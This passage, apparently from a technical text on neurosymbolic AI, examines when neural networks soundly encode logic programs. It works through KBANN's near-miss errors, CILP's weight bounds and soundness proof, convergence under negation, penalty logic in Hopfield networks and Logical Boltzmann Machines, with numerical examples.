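The weak signal is a side effect of the cross-entropy error, which Towell and Shavlik adopted for good reasons. With squared error, the faulty network would receive the slightly larger correction, about 0.098 compared with 0.092.

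A correct encoding may not do better either. Its larger error during training indicates that something is missing, but not what. Even if the network starts with a sound encoding, backpropagation on the outbreak data could use the connections that KBANN adds at weight zero to learn the same spurious correlation, that the symptoms suffice without the test.

### A larger ω or a different bias

Increasing ω can fix this error. With ω = 5, a rule that lacks one condition outputs 0.08, and five such rules leave the "or" neuron at 0.35, which correctly counts as false. Programs with more rules or longer bodies need a larger ω, so no single value suits all programs. CILP's designers later derived a minimum weight from the size of the program.

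Large weights also make a network harder to train. Backpropagation multiplies the correction for a hidden neuron by the slope of its sigmoid, which is almost flat when the neuron's output is near 0 or 1. When one condition of a rule is unmet, raising ω from 4 to 10 reduces the correction that reaches the rule's "and" neuron about sixfold for the same output error, even though the connection that carries the correction is stronger. This may be why Towell and Shavlik found that a value as low as 4 worked well.

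Changing the biases instead removes one mistake but introduces the other. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) give KBANN's biases an adjustable margin φ, which equals ω/2 in the original. Setting φ to 1 while keeping ω at 4 makes the neurons harder to switch on, and five near misses then produce only 0.11. But the neuron for a fully satisfied rule outputs 0.73 instead of 0.88, and the "or" neuron above it outputs 0.48, so the atom comes out false even though one of its rules is satisfied.

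### The later proof

Odense and d'Avila Garcez write that KBANN had no soundness proof before theirs, which is hard to reconcile with the reference to Towell's thesis. Their result, for a simplified version of KBANN, is that feed-forward networks with positive weights and binarised neurons, whose values are exactly 0 or 1, are semantically equivalent to acyclic logic programs without negation when neurons are read as atoms.

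The translation from programs to networks uses KBANN's construction with "and" and "or" gates and gives each fact a bias that keeps its neuron on. An acyclic program has exactly one fixed point, and the network settles on it. The near-miss problem disappears because a rule with an unmet condition now sends exactly 0, however many such rules there are. In the other direction, positive weights guarantee that switching an input on never switches a neuron off, so one can list the minimal sets of inputs that activate a neuron and turn each set into the body of a rule.

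This result covers the promoter rules but not the splice-junction rules, because the splice-junction rules use "not". It is probably easy to extend, since a step neuron handles a weight of −ω correctly and acyclic programs with negation also have exactly one fixed point.

Replacing the sigmoid with a step function is a more serious restriction, because a step function is flat everywhere except at its jump and so gives backpropagation no usable gradient. The theorem therefore covers a network that Towell and Shavlik's method could not train. It does not establish when the sigmoid version matches its rules, and it does not apply after training, because training can make any weight negative.

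## CILP and its soundness proof

CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming) also uses smooth, trainable neurons, but it sets their weights so that near misses can't add up to a false conclusion as they do in KBANN. D'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) adapted Hölldobler and Kalinke's network to such neurons in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*. They fixed in advance how close to its extremes a neuron's value must be to count as true or false, then derived a minimum weight that keeps every neuron within those limits.

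The method accepts any propositional logic program, including programs with cycles and negated atoms in their rules. Negation is *negation by failure*, so "not D" holds whenever the program gives no grounds for D.

### From a program to a network

CILP's neurons take values between −1 and 1. Their activation function is the bipolar sigmoid

$$h(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta x}} - 1,$$

where β sets the steepness of the curve. A number $A_{\min}$ between 0 and 1 serves as the cut-off. An atom is true if its neuron has a value of at least $A_{\min}$, false if the value is at most $-A_{\min}$, and unknown in between.

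For each rule, let k be the number of literals (atoms or negated atoms) in its body, and let μ be the number of rules that share its head. The translation then has six steps:

1. Find MAX, the largest value of k or μ anywhere in the program.
2. Choose a cut-off $A_{\min}$ that is greater than (MAX − 1)/(MAX + 1).
3. Choose a weight W that satisfies
$$W \ge \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln(1+A_{\min})-\ln(1-A_{\min})}{\text{MAX}\,(A_{\min}-1)+A_{\min}+1}.$$
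4. Add one hidden neuron for each rule. Connect it to the input neurons of the atoms in the body, with weight W for a positive atom and −W for a negated one, and to the output neuron of the head with weight W.
5. Set the thresholds, which each neuron subtracts from its weighted sum:
$$\theta_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(1+A_{\min})(k-1)}{2}\,W, \qquad \theta_{\text{output}} = \frac{(1+A_{\min})(1-\mu)}{2}\,W.$$
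6. Connect each output neuron to the input neuron of the same atom with weight 1, so that the result of one pass becomes the input of the next.

Input neurons pass their values on unchanged. As in KBANN, the engineer can add missing connections with weight zero.

### Where the bounds come from

Take a hidden neuron whose rule has k literals, and suppose that every input is clearly true or clearly false. If the body holds, each literal contributes at least $A_{\min}W$, so the weighted sum is at least

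$$kA_{\min}W.$$

If the body fails, at least one literal contributes $-A_{\min}W$ or less. The other k − 1 contribute at most W each, so the sum is at most

$$(k-1)W - A_{\min}W.$$

The neuron can tell the two cases apart only if the first number is greater than the second. Rearranging gives $A_{\min} > (k-1)/(k+1)$, which is the condition in step 2. The hidden threshold in step 5 is the midpoint between the two numbers. Its distance to either of them is

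$$\frac{W}{2}\,\big[k(A_{\min}-1)+A_{\min}+1\big].$$

For the next layer to work, the neuron's value must reach $A_{\min}$ or $-A_{\min}$, not just fall on the correct side of zero. The sigmoid reaches $A_{\min}$ when its argument is $\frac{1}{\beta}[\ln(1+A_{\min})-\ln(1-A_{\min})]$. Requiring the distance above to be at least this large gives the bound on W.

An output neuron leads to the same condition. If none of its μ rules fires, the weighted sum is at most $-\mu A_{\min}W$. If at least one fires, the sum is at least $A_{\min}W-(\mu-1)W$, even if each of the others contributes $-W$. The output threshold is the midpoint of these two bounds, and its distance from each is the same expression as for a hidden neuron, with μ in place of k. One value of W therefore works for both layers if it is large enough for the longest body and for the atom with the most rules.

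A cut-off just above its minimum is an expensive choice, as the bound shows for MAX = 3 and β = 1:

| $A_{\min}$ | Smallest permitted W |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 12.37 |
| 0.60 | 6.93 |
| 0.70 | 4.34 |
| 0.85 | 3.59 |
| 0.95 | 4.07 |
| 0.99 | 5.40 |

With a low cut-off, the sums for a satisfied and an unsatisfied body lie close together, so only a large weight can separate them. A very high cut-off also takes a large weight, because every neuron has to come close to 1 or −1. The cut-off that needs the smallest weight lies between these extremes, and that weight grows slowly with MAX, from about 3.6 at MAX = 3 to 5.0 at MAX = 10 and 7.6 at MAX = 100. Large programs therefore don't need enormous weights, although the total input to a neuron with many connections can still be large.

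On the scale from −1 to 1, KBANN's thresholds are exactly those of CILP with $A_{\min}$ = 1. They are therefore correct for neurons that output −1 or 1, but sigmoid neurons never reach these values. KBANN's usual weight of 4 becomes W = 2 on this scale, which is below CILP's minimum for every program, even one whose rules each have a single condition.

### A program worked through

*Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) illustrates the translation with this program:

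- A if B, C and not D
- A if E and F
- B

The longest body has three literals, and no atom is the head of more than two rules, so MAX = 3. The cut-off must exceed 2/4 = 0.5. With $A_{\min}$ = 0.6 and β = 1, the numerator of the bound is 2 × ln 4 ≈ 2.77 and the denominator is 3 × (−0.4) + 1.6 = 0.4, so W must be at least 6.93. The calculation below uses W = 7.

The three hidden neurons have thresholds of 11.2, 5.6 and −5.6. The last neuron, which represents the fact B, has no incoming connections, so its negative threshold keeps it on. The output neurons for A and B have thresholds of −5.6 and 0. The atoms C, D, E and F are not the head of any rule, so the same formula with μ = 0 gives their output neurons a threshold of 5.6, which keeps them off.

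Suppose that the input makes B, C and E true and the other atoms false.

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: B, C, not D | 7 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 21 | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| Rule 2: E, F | 7 × (1 − 1) = 0 | −5.6 | −0.99 |
| Rule 3: fact B | 0 | 5.6 | 0.99 |
| Output A | 0.05 | 5.65 | 0.99 |
| Output B | 6.95 | 6.95 | 1.00 |
| Outputs C, D, E, F | 0 | −5.6 | −0.99 |

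D is false, so its input is −1, and multiplying by the weight of −7 gives +7. One rule for A sends about 1 to A's output neuron and the other sends about −1, so they almost cancel out. The neuron's negative threshold then activates it, because one satisfied rule is enough to make A true.

The output represents {A, B}, which is also what $T_P$ returns for {B, C, E}. On the second pass, C is false, so rule 1 no longer fires and A switches off. The network now represents {B}, and further passes change nothing. {B} is the program's only fixed point because no rule derives C, E or F.

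To find out what follows if C and E are true, an engineer has to hold those two inputs at 1. This amounts to adding C and E to the program as facts, and A then stays on.

These inputs were far from the cut-off. The bounds must also work for the least favourable inputs, and W = 7 only just satisfies them. If B and C are 0.6 and D is −0.6, all three conditions hold by the smallest permitted margin. The weighted sum is 12.6, the total is 1.4, and the hidden neuron's value is 0.604. If B and C are 1 but D is 0.6, the body fails by the smallest margin. The weighted sum is then 9.8, the total is −1.4, and the neuron's value is −0.604.

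The weights depend on the whole program. If rule 1 had a fourth condition, MAX would be 4 and the cut-off would have to exceed 3/5. A cut-off of 0.6 would no longer work with any weight, because four barely satisfied conditions would produce the same sum as three fully satisfied conditions and one barely unsatisfied one. Adding one condition can therefore require recalculating every weight in the network.

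### One pass computes the operator

The arithmetic above contains most of the soundness proof. Suppose that every input neuron has a value in one of the two permitted ranges, from $A_{\min}$ to 1 or from −1 to $-A_{\min}$. The proof then has three steps:

1. A hidden neuron's value is at least $A_{\min}$ if the body of its rule holds, and at most $-A_{\min}$ if it does not. This follows from the two bounds on the weighted sum, because the sigmoid increases with its argument.
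2. An output neuron's value is at least $A_{\min}$ if some rule for its atom fires, and at most $-A_{\min}$ if none does.
3. An atom therefore comes out true exactly when some rule with that head has a satisfied body. That is the definition of $T_P$, so one pass through the network computes one application of $T_P$.

The output values lie in the same two ranges that the proof assumes for the inputs, so the argument applies to every later pass and the small deviations from 1 and −1 never accumulate. A CILP network can therefore apply its rules any number of times, whereas in KBANN a fully satisfied chain of rules can fade to "false" after three levels.

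CILP avoids KBANN's error in the hospital example, where five near misses led to a diagnosis of infection. Here MAX = 5. With $A_{\min}$ = 0.9 and W = 4.5, each hidden neuron outputs −0.97, and the output neuron's total is 4.5 × 5 × (−0.97) + 17.1 ≈ −4.8. Its value is therefore −0.98, which means "not infected". Before training, then, nearly satisfied rules cannot add up to a conclusion in a CILP network, however many there are.

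The proof depends on its assumption about the inputs. Entering 0, the middle of the unknown range, for an unknown atom can lead to an unsound conclusion. In the worked program, suppose that B is true, D is false and C is unknown, with values of 1, −1 and 0. The weighted sum at the first hidden neuron is 7 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 14, which exceeds the threshold of 11.2, so the neuron's value is 0.89. If E and F are false, the output neuron for A reaches 0.98, so the network outputs A as true even though C has not been established.

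This does not depend on the numbers chosen. If one of k ≥ 2 conditions has the value 0 and the others hold fully, the weighted sum is (k − 1)W. The threshold is (k − 1)W times $(1+A_{\min})/2$, which is less than 1, so the sum always exceeds the threshold. Entering −1 instead of 0 solves the problem for positive conditions and agrees with negation by failure, which treats an atom as false when there are no grounds for it. A network whose inputs come from measurements or another network may well produce values between the two ranges, which the soundness proof does not cover.

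### When repeated passes settle

Computing $T_P$ correctly is useful for inference only if repeated applications converge. Negation complicates this because making an atom true can invalidate another conclusion.

*Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* discusses the example of a driver pressing the brake. A listener assumes that the car slows down unless something unusual, such as ice on the road, gives reason to think otherwise. As a program, this becomes "the car slows if the brake is pressed and nothing is abnormal" and "something is abnormal if there is ice". Add the facts that the brake is pressed and that there is ice, and start with every atom false:

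| Pass | Atoms that come out true |
|---|---|
| 1 | brake, ice |
| 2 | brake, ice, abnormal, slows |
| 3 | brake, ice, abnormal |
| 4 | brake, ice, abnormal |

After the second pass, the network represents the car as slowing down, because the information about the ice has not yet reached the rule that depends on it. The network drops this conclusion on the third pass. An observer who reads the output too early gets a wrong answer, even though the encoding is sound.

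The program settles because it is acyclic, which means each atom can be assigned a level so that the head of every rule has a higher level than all the atoms in its body. "Brake" and "ice" have the lowest level, "abnormal" the next and "slows" the highest. Each pass gives one more level its final values, just as a feed-forward network settles layer by layer, so a program with n levels settles after at most n passes, whatever values its atoms start with.

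The convergence theorem for CILP covers a larger class, the *acceptable* programs, which Apt and Pedreschi defined in 1993. From any starting assignment, the recurrent network for an acceptable program converges to a state that represents the program's only fixed point. Acceptability relaxes the requirement on levels by checking each body from left to right only up to the first literal that is false in a suitable logical model of the program. For example, "A if B and A" is acceptable if no rule has B as its head. The program is not acyclic, because A depends on itself, but B is false, so the check stops before it reaches the A in the body. The rule fails the test if it is written as "A if A and B", although $T_P$ and the network are unchanged. Order matters because the definition comes from the study of when Prolog programs terminate, and Prolog reads bodies from left to right.

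For acceptable programs, the fixed point is also the only *stable model*, which is a supported model whose true atoms can all be derived step by step, taking only the false atoms as given. Other programs can have fixed points that are not stable models. The program "A if A" has two fixed points, one with A false and one with A true, but only the first is a stable model, because the only way to derive A is to assume it. A CILP network for this program that starts with A true keeps it true indefinitely.

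Other programs make the network oscillate. Suppose that Ann is on duty if Bob is not, and Bob is on duty if Ann is not. This program has two fixed points, one with only Ann on duty and one with only Bob, and both are stable models. But if the network starts with neither on duty, the first pass puts both on duty, the second takes both off, and the pattern repeats forever. No permitted choice of weights can prevent this, because every such choice makes the network compute $T_P$, and $T_P$ itself oscillates.

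Even when a program has no negation, its network can oscillate from some starting states. With the rules "A if B" and "B if A", a network that starts with only A true moves to only B true and back again. If it starts with both false, which is the least model, it stays there.

### From one pass to a semantic encoding

The CILP proof concerns single passes, while the definition of a semantic encoding concerns limit states. Theorem 4.1 of Odense and d'Avila Garcez connects the two. Let P be a logic program, N a network and $i$ an encoding map that sends each state to a single truth assignment. N is a semantic encoding of P, with union as the aggregation function, if three conditions hold:

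- Every supported model of P is the assignment for some state of the network.
- Both $T_P$ and the network always converge to a fixed point.
- For every state x, $i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x))$.

In the third condition, N(x) is the state that follows x after one full step of computation. The equation means that updating the network and then reading its state gives the same assignment as reading the state first and then applying the program.

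The proof shows that $\mathcal{M}_N$ contains exactly the supported models. Let M be a supported model, which is by definition a fixed point of $T_P$. By the first condition, some state x represents M. If the network runs from x until it reaches a fixed point, each step applies $T_P$ to the represented assignment, by the third condition. Since $T_P$ leaves M unchanged, the final state still represents M, so M belongs to $\mathcal{M}_N$. Conversely, let x be a fixed point of the network. Since N(x) = x, the third condition gives $T_P(i(x)) = i(x)$, so x represents a supported model.

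Proposition 4.3 applies this to CILP. If $T_P$ converges, then a CILP network is a semantic encoding of P under a neurons-as-atoms map. The first condition holds because every atom has a neuron, so some state represents each possible assignment. The third is the result about single passes, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez take from an earlier proof. The second is the assumption that $T_P$ converges from every starting assignment. The duty roster fails this condition because it converges from only two of its four assignments. The pair "A if B" and "B if A" also fails it, because its network has limit states in which only one atom is true, and these are not supported models.

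Some details of the proposition need more care, starting with timing. Odense and d'Avila Garcez set the computation time to 3, because an input takes one update to affect the hidden layer, another to affect the output layer and a third to return to the input layer. They read an atom from its input neuron if it has one and otherwise from its output neuron. However, if all neurons update at once, the output layer after three updates depends on its own starting values rather than the input layer's. The value read for an atom that has only an output neuron can then differ from the one $T_P$ gives after the first step. Giving every atom a neuron in both layers and reading only the input layer avoids this.

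The second detail is what it means for a sigmoid network to converge. The proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes that the network reaches a fixed point after finitely many updates. For acyclic programs it does, because each level stops changing once the levels below it have stopped. For the program "A if A", however, the value of A approaches its limit without ever reaching it. The conclusion still holds if one works with limit states instead. Once $T_P$ has settled, each neuron's value stays within one of the two permitted ranges. These ranges include their endpoints, so the limit lies in the same range and represents the same truth value.

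Finally, the state space has to exclude unknown values. The network for "A if A" has another stable state in which the neuron for A is exactly 0, and this state represents neither of the program's supported models.

These repairs limit what "sound" means here without changing how one builds a CILP network. The network matches its program when its inputs are clearly true or false, when iterating $T_P$ converges from every starting point, and when the rules are meant to describe the situation completely. The last condition comes from the supported reading, as in the sprinkler example.

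Within these limits, the third condition rules out an untrained CILP network that, like the altered weather network, reaches the right assignment by the wrong steps.

### Extensions that reuse the proof

D'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay also apply CILP to extended logic programs in *Theory Refinement in Neural Networks*, a chapter of their 2002 book *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*. Extended programs distinguish having no grounds for C from having grounds to believe that C is false. The translation can treat "C is false" as a new atom with its own neuron. If the neurons for C and "C is false" are both off, the truth of C is undetermined. This represents missing information without using the value 0, which would trigger the error described above. The programmer must still ensure that the rules never switch both neurons on.

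Odense and d'Avila Garcez list further variants that implement a consequence operator in the same way, for answer-set, modal, temporal, epistemic and intuitionistic programs. They say that repeating Proposition 4.3 for each is a straightforward exercise.

The proof carries over to modal logic, which deals with what is necessary or possible, and to its epistemic version, which deals with what someone knows. In epistemic logic, for example, Ann knows that it is raining if it is raining in every situation she considers possible. If there are three such situations, rain can be represented by three atoms, one per situation. "Ann knows that it is raining" then becomes the head of an ordinary rule with three conditions, which a CILP hidden neuron can evaluate. The bounds still hold, provided that MAX reflects the number of situations.

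Temporal programs work similarly, with one copy of each atom for every point in time. A rule such as "the grass is wet at the next moment if it is raining now" only links atoms at one moment to atoms at the next, so it never creates a cycle. However, the copies increase the number of neurons. Twenty atoms over fifty moments become a thousand atoms in the network, and the number of moments has to be fixed in advance.

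Some extensions of CILP need a new soundness proof. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* adapts CILP to norms, such as legal or moral rules, where one rule may take priority over another. One of its examples has three norms: there must be no dog around the house; if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign; and if there is a dog, there must be a sign. The adapted networks implement priorities with negative weights between the hidden and output layers, which the standard translation never uses. A higher-priority rule can then suppress another rule's conclusion even when that other rule fires, so Step 2 of the original proof no longer applies.

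### The limit set by first-order logic

CILP represents atoms as neurons, an approach that fails for first-order programs with infinitely many atoms. One such program consists of the fact "0 is even" and the rule "n + 1 is even if n is not even", where n is any natural number.

Each pass of the operator still makes the answers correct for one more number, but no pass makes them correct for all numbers. The operator starts with no number counted as even, so the first pass counts all of them as even. The second pass leaves only 0, the third gives 0 and every number from 2 upwards, and the fourth gives exactly 0 and 2.

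If only finitely many objects matter, one can replace the variables with names in every possible way, which is called *grounding*, and apply CILP to the result. The soundness proof still holds, but with a hundred objects, a rule with three variables needs a million hidden neurons. Guillame-Bert, Broda and d'Avila Garcez observed in *First-order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* that neurosymbolic learning had mostly dealt with ground rules and had produced few results on learning relations.

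Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe another encoding, for acyclic first-order programs, that represents a whole truth assignment as a single real number instead of using a neuron for each atom. Each atom can have its own digit, with atoms at lower levels taking the more significant digits. In the example with even numbers, each pass corrects one more digit. In general, if two assignments agree on all atoms up to some level, then after one application of $T_P$ they agree up to at least the next level. Each pass brings the corresponding numbers closer together, so Banach's contraction theorem guarantees a single fixed point that every run approaches. A neural network can approximate the operator on these numbers as closely as desired. The encoding is approximate, and its accuracy depends on how many digits the network gets right.

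Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler later built networks for acyclic first-order programs that are correct up to a chosen level. According to *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), their construction lists every assignment to the atoms up to that level, computes what $T_P$ returns for each, and adds a hidden neuron to store each result. With 20 atoms, this takes more than a million hidden neurons, whereas CILP needs one for each ground rule. The paper says that such a network effectively memorises the operator, and that it is not obvious how to recover an explicit program from the weights.

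A lookup table of this kind, like a CILP network, is correct for every assignment it covers, but it can be harder to edit. An engineer can remove a rule from a CILP network by deleting its hidden neuron and adjusting the threshold of its head. Removing the same rule from the table may affect thousands of stored results, because no part of the network corresponds to the rule. Agreement with $T_P$ therefore guarantees correct reasoning steps for every assignment covered, but it does not guarantee that anyone can find or edit the rules in the network.

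## Energy-based networks and Logical Boltzmann Machines

CILP's soundness proof follows the network pass by pass. For energy-based networks, researchers instead assign a number, the *energy*, to every state of the network and prove that the states with the lowest energy represent exactly the logical models of the knowledge base. This works for any propositional formula, not just for rules with a single atom as their head. But it does not establish whether the network ever reaches such a state.

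### Penalty logic

*Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) introduced *penalty logic*, in which every sentence has a confidence value. The penalty of a truth assignment is the sum of the confidence values of the sentences it makes false. The logical models are the assignments with the lowest penalty, so even a contradictory knowledge base has at least one model.

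Odense and d'Avila Garcez give an example with two sentences: "A or B" with confidence $c_1$, and "not B" with confidence $c_2$.

| A | B | Sentence violated | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | A or B | $c_1$ |
| false | true | not B | $c_2$ |
| true | false | none | 0 |
| true | true | not B | $c_2$ |

The only logical model makes A true and B false, whatever the two confidence values are. These values matter when sentences conflict. If we add "not A" with confidence $c_3$, no assignment satisfies all three sentences, and the logical model is the assignment that violates only the sentence with the lowest confidence.

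New information can also cancel a conclusion, which is why Pinkas calls the logic non-monotonic. In his example, which Tran and colleagues repeat, Republicans tend not to be pacifists and Quakers tend to be pacifists, each with confidence 10. If we know only that Nixon is a Republican, the conclusion with the lowest penalty is that he is not a pacifist. Once we learn that he is also a Quaker, both answers have a penalty of 10, and the knowledge base entails neither.

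### From penalties to weights

A *Hopfield network* consists of step neurons with symmetric connections, so the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i, and no neuron connects to itself. Its energy is

$$E(x) = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}x_ix_j - \sum_i b_ix_i.$$

Switching neuron i on changes the energy by the negative of its total input. Since the neuron switches on only if that total is zero or more, and off only if it is negative, no update raises the energy. The network therefore settles in a *local minimum*, a state in which switching any single neuron would not lower the energy. This argument requires the neurons to update one at a time.

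To turn the example into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0. The product $c_1(1-A)(1-B)$ equals $c_1$ when A and B are both false and 0 otherwise, so the total penalty is

$$c_1(1-A)(1-B) + c_2B = c_1 - c_1A - (c_1-c_2)B + c_1AB.$$

Comparing this with the energy function gives a weight of $-c_1$ between the two neurons, a bias of $c_1$ for A and a bias of $c_1-c_2$ for B. The constant term $c_1$ does not affect which state has the lowest energy.

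Translating a network into logic is just as direct. A positive weight w between two neurons becomes the sentence "both are on" with confidence w, and a negative weight becomes "they are not both on". Biases become sentences about single atoms. Pinkas states that penalty logic can describe every symmetric network and that every sentence of the logic can be represented by such a network. *Symmetric Neural Networks and Propositional Logic Satisfiability* proves the version without penalties, in which the minima of the energy function are exactly the assignments that satisfy a formula.

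Sentences about three or more atoms produce products such as xyz, but the energy function contains only products of pairs, so the network needs hidden neurons. For example, −xyz is the minimum of −h(x + y + z − 2) over h = 0 and h = 1, because turning on the hidden neuron h lowers the energy only if all three atoms are true. Pinkas (1993), in *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, gives an algorithm that translates any formula in linear time and space.

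### A correct energy function with a wrong answer

For example, the sentences "A if and only if B", with confidence 10, and "A", with confidence 1, both hold only when A and B are true. The translation gives a weight of 20 between the neurons for A and B, and biases of −9 for A and −10 for B.

| State (A, B) | Penalty | What a single update can do |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | nothing |
| (0, 0) | 1 | nothing |
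| (1, 0) | 10 | switch A off or B on |
| (0, 1) | 11 | switch A on or B off |

If both neurons are initially off, their total inputs are −9 and −10, so they stay off. The logical model has a penalty lower by 1, but to reach it the network would first have to pass through a state with a penalty of at least 10. If the starting state and the order of updates are random, half of all runs end with both neurons off.

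The energy function matches the knowledge base perfectly, but the network is not even a neural model of it, because one of its limit states makes the sentence "A" false. Odense and d'Avila Garcez rule out such cases in Proposition 4.4 by assuming that the Hopfield network always converges to a global minimum, a state with the lowest possible energy. Under this assumption, the network is a semantic encoding of a penalty-logic knowledge base. They name local minima as the obstacle to full semantic equivalence between Hopfield networks and penalty logic.

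As a remedy, they mention simulated annealing, which allows random upward moves in energy and can guarantee a global minimum, but only if these moves become rarer very slowly. Pinkas describes energy minimisation as trading time for correctness, because the probability of a correct answer grows with the time available. His thesis, *Logical Interference in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (1993), gives an algorithm that finds a global minimum efficiently for certain network layouts, and proves negative results for less restricted ones. A fast method for all networks is unlikely to exist, since it would also solve satisfiability, for which nobody knows a generally fast algorithm.

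Translating this network's weights back into logic gives "A and B" with confidence 20, "not A" with 9 and "not B" with 10. Every assignment's penalty is 19 higher under these sentences than under the original pair, so both sets have the same logical model, but the new set doesn't include "A if and only if B". The energy function therefore preserves what the knowledge base entails but not its original sentences.

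### One hidden unit for each way of being true

A *restricted Boltzmann machine* (RBM) has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. Each hidden unit can update independently of the others given the visible units, which makes RBMs easier to train than general symmetric networks. Pinkas's translation can require connections between hidden units, which an RBM does not allow. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2023), Tran and d'Avila Garcez avoid these connections by rewriting the formula first, and call the resulting networks Logical Boltzmann Machines (LBMs).

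The rewritten formula is in *disjunctive normal form*, a list of conjunctions joined by "or". It is *strict* if no assignment makes more than one of the conjunctions true. "A or B" is not strict because A and B can both be true, but it is equivalent to "A or (B and not A)", which is strict. A strict form of "if A then C" is "(not A) or (A and C)". A disjunction of n literals turns into n conjunctions.

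Each conjunct j gets a hidden unit $h_j$. Let $T_j$ be the set of its positive atoms and $K_j$ the set of its negated ones. The energy is

$$E(x,h) = -\sum_j h_j\Big(\sum_{t\in T_j}x_t - \sum_{k\in K_j}x_k - |T_j| + \varepsilon\Big), \qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

If the conjunct is true, the expression in brackets equals ε, and switching the unit on lowers the energy by ε. If even one literal fails, the expression is at most ε − 1, which is negative, so the energy is lowest with the unit off. Since at most one conjunct can be true,

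$$\min_h E(x,h) = \begin{cases} -\varepsilon & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies the formula}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the equivalence theorem. Every propositional formula has a strict normal form, so every formula has an LBM.

Strictness matters because without it the two disjuncts of "A or B" would each contribute −ε when both atoms are true. That assignment would then have lower energy than the other two logical models, so a network that minimised its energy would be a neural model of the formula but not a semantic encoding.

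The theorem uses the classical reading of a knowledge base. The three sentences of the weather program are together equivalent to "A and C", which needs a single hidden unit with no connection to B, the sprinkler. The lowest-energy states therefore include one with the sprinkler on and one with it off, whereas a CILP network always switches it off. An LBM can also reason backwards. If it encodes "if A then C" and C is held at 0, then A is 0 in every lowest-energy state.

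### Exclusive-or

Tran and colleagues build an LBM for the formula "z if and only if exactly one of x and y is true". Its strict normal form has four conjuncts, one for each satisfying assignment. With ε = 0.5, the total inputs of the hidden units are:

- $h_1$ (not x, not y, not z): −x − y − z + 0.5
- $h_2$ (not x, y, z): −x + y + z − 1.5
- $h_3$ (x, not y, z): x − y + z − 1.5
- $h_4$ (x, y, not z): x + y − z − 1.5

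The chapter prints one of these terms twice and omits the one for $h_3$, but its general formula gives the version here.

| x, y, z | Formula | Unit with positive input | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | true | $h_1$ | −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | false | none | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | false | none | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | true | $h_2$ | −0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | false | none | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | true | $h_3$ | −0.5 |
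| 1, 1, 0 | true | $h_4$ | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | false | none | 0 |

The table confirms the theorem and also shows why the search can be hard. All four unsatisfying assignments have the same minimum energy. In a larger formula, too, an assignment one literal away from a solution has the same minimum energy as one twenty literals away, so minimum energy alone does not indicate which direction to search.

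With step neurons, this network can even settle on a wrong answer. If it starts at (0, 0, 1), all hidden units switch off, and each visible unit then has a total input of 0. Under the convention that a neuron switches on at zero, the network moves to (1, 1, 1), where the formula is false, and stays there.

LBMs avoid this trap by updating at random. In *Gibbs sampling*, the network alternately draws the hidden units given the visible ones and the visible units given the hidden ones. A unit switches on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its total input times a constant c, the *confidence value*. For the exclusive-or network, one can calculate exactly what c does:

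| c | Long-run share of satisfying assignments | Chance per round that a true conjunct's unit is off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 38% |
| 5 | 91% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.67% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 0.0045% |

Truth values chosen by coin toss would satisfy the formula 50% of the time, so at c = 1 the network does barely better than chance, despite a complete proof that it is equivalent to the formula. A high c makes the samples reliable, but the sampler then rarely leaves a solution it has found, so finding all the solutions takes longer.

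The normal form can also become very large. The formula "an even number of these n atoms are true" needs $2^{n-1}$ conjuncts, which for 20 atoms means more than half a million hidden units. Tran and colleagues note that the conversion is the computationally demanding part. If the formula is already a conjunction of clauses, each a disjunction of literals, they convert each clause separately and add the energies. An assignment that satisfies all M clauses then has a minimum energy of −Mε. Converting M clauses over N atoms increases the size from the order of M × N to M × N². The energy now falls as more clauses are satisfied, which guides the search but also allows local minima.

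### Searching for every solution

In their main reasoning experiment, Tran and d'Avila Garcez used formulas that require all of M atoms and at least one of N others to be true. Such a formula has $2^N-1$ satisfying assignments out of $2^{M+N}$. They ran Gibbs sampling from random starts, 100 times per setting, and counted the samples needed to find every satisfying assignment.

With M = 20 and N = 10, the network found all 1,023 solutions after about 7.5 million samples, or 0.75% of the roughly one billion possible assignments. Random guessing would need about eight billion samples on average to find them all, so the energy function helps. The search took 68 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for N up to 8.

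With M = 30, the share fell to 0.37%, but the search space has about a trillion assignments, so this is still around four billion samples. The number of solutions did not change, yet finding them took about 500 times as many samples. The number of samples therefore grows almost as fast as the search space, even though the percentage falls. A person can also solve these formulas easily by setting the M atoms to true and listing the combinations of the others.

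Every assignment the network accepted did satisfy the formula. Tran and colleagues say this is what the theorem predicts, but their acceptance test does not use the minimum energy. It uses the *free energy*, which takes all settings of the hidden units into account:

$$F(x) = -\sum_j \log\big(1+e^{c\,t_j(x)}\big),$$

where $t_j(x)$ is the total input of hidden unit j. They accepted a sample if F was at most $-\log(1+e^{c\varepsilon})$, with c = 5 and ε = 0.5. A true conjunct contributes −2.579, which is exactly the threshold, but a conjunct that lacks one literal still contributes −0.079. If all M atoms are true and all N others are false, the formula is false, but all N conjuncts lack exactly one literal. With N = 10, the near misses add up to only −0.79. With N = 33, they would reach −2.60, and the test would accept an assignment that violates the formula.

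This calculation uses their published settings, though they tested N only up to 10. The error is the same near-miss problem that KBANN has, because with ε = 0.5, an LBM's hidden unit has the same weights and bias as KBANN's "and" neuron, with c in place of ω. Checking each accepted sample directly against the formula would avoid the error.

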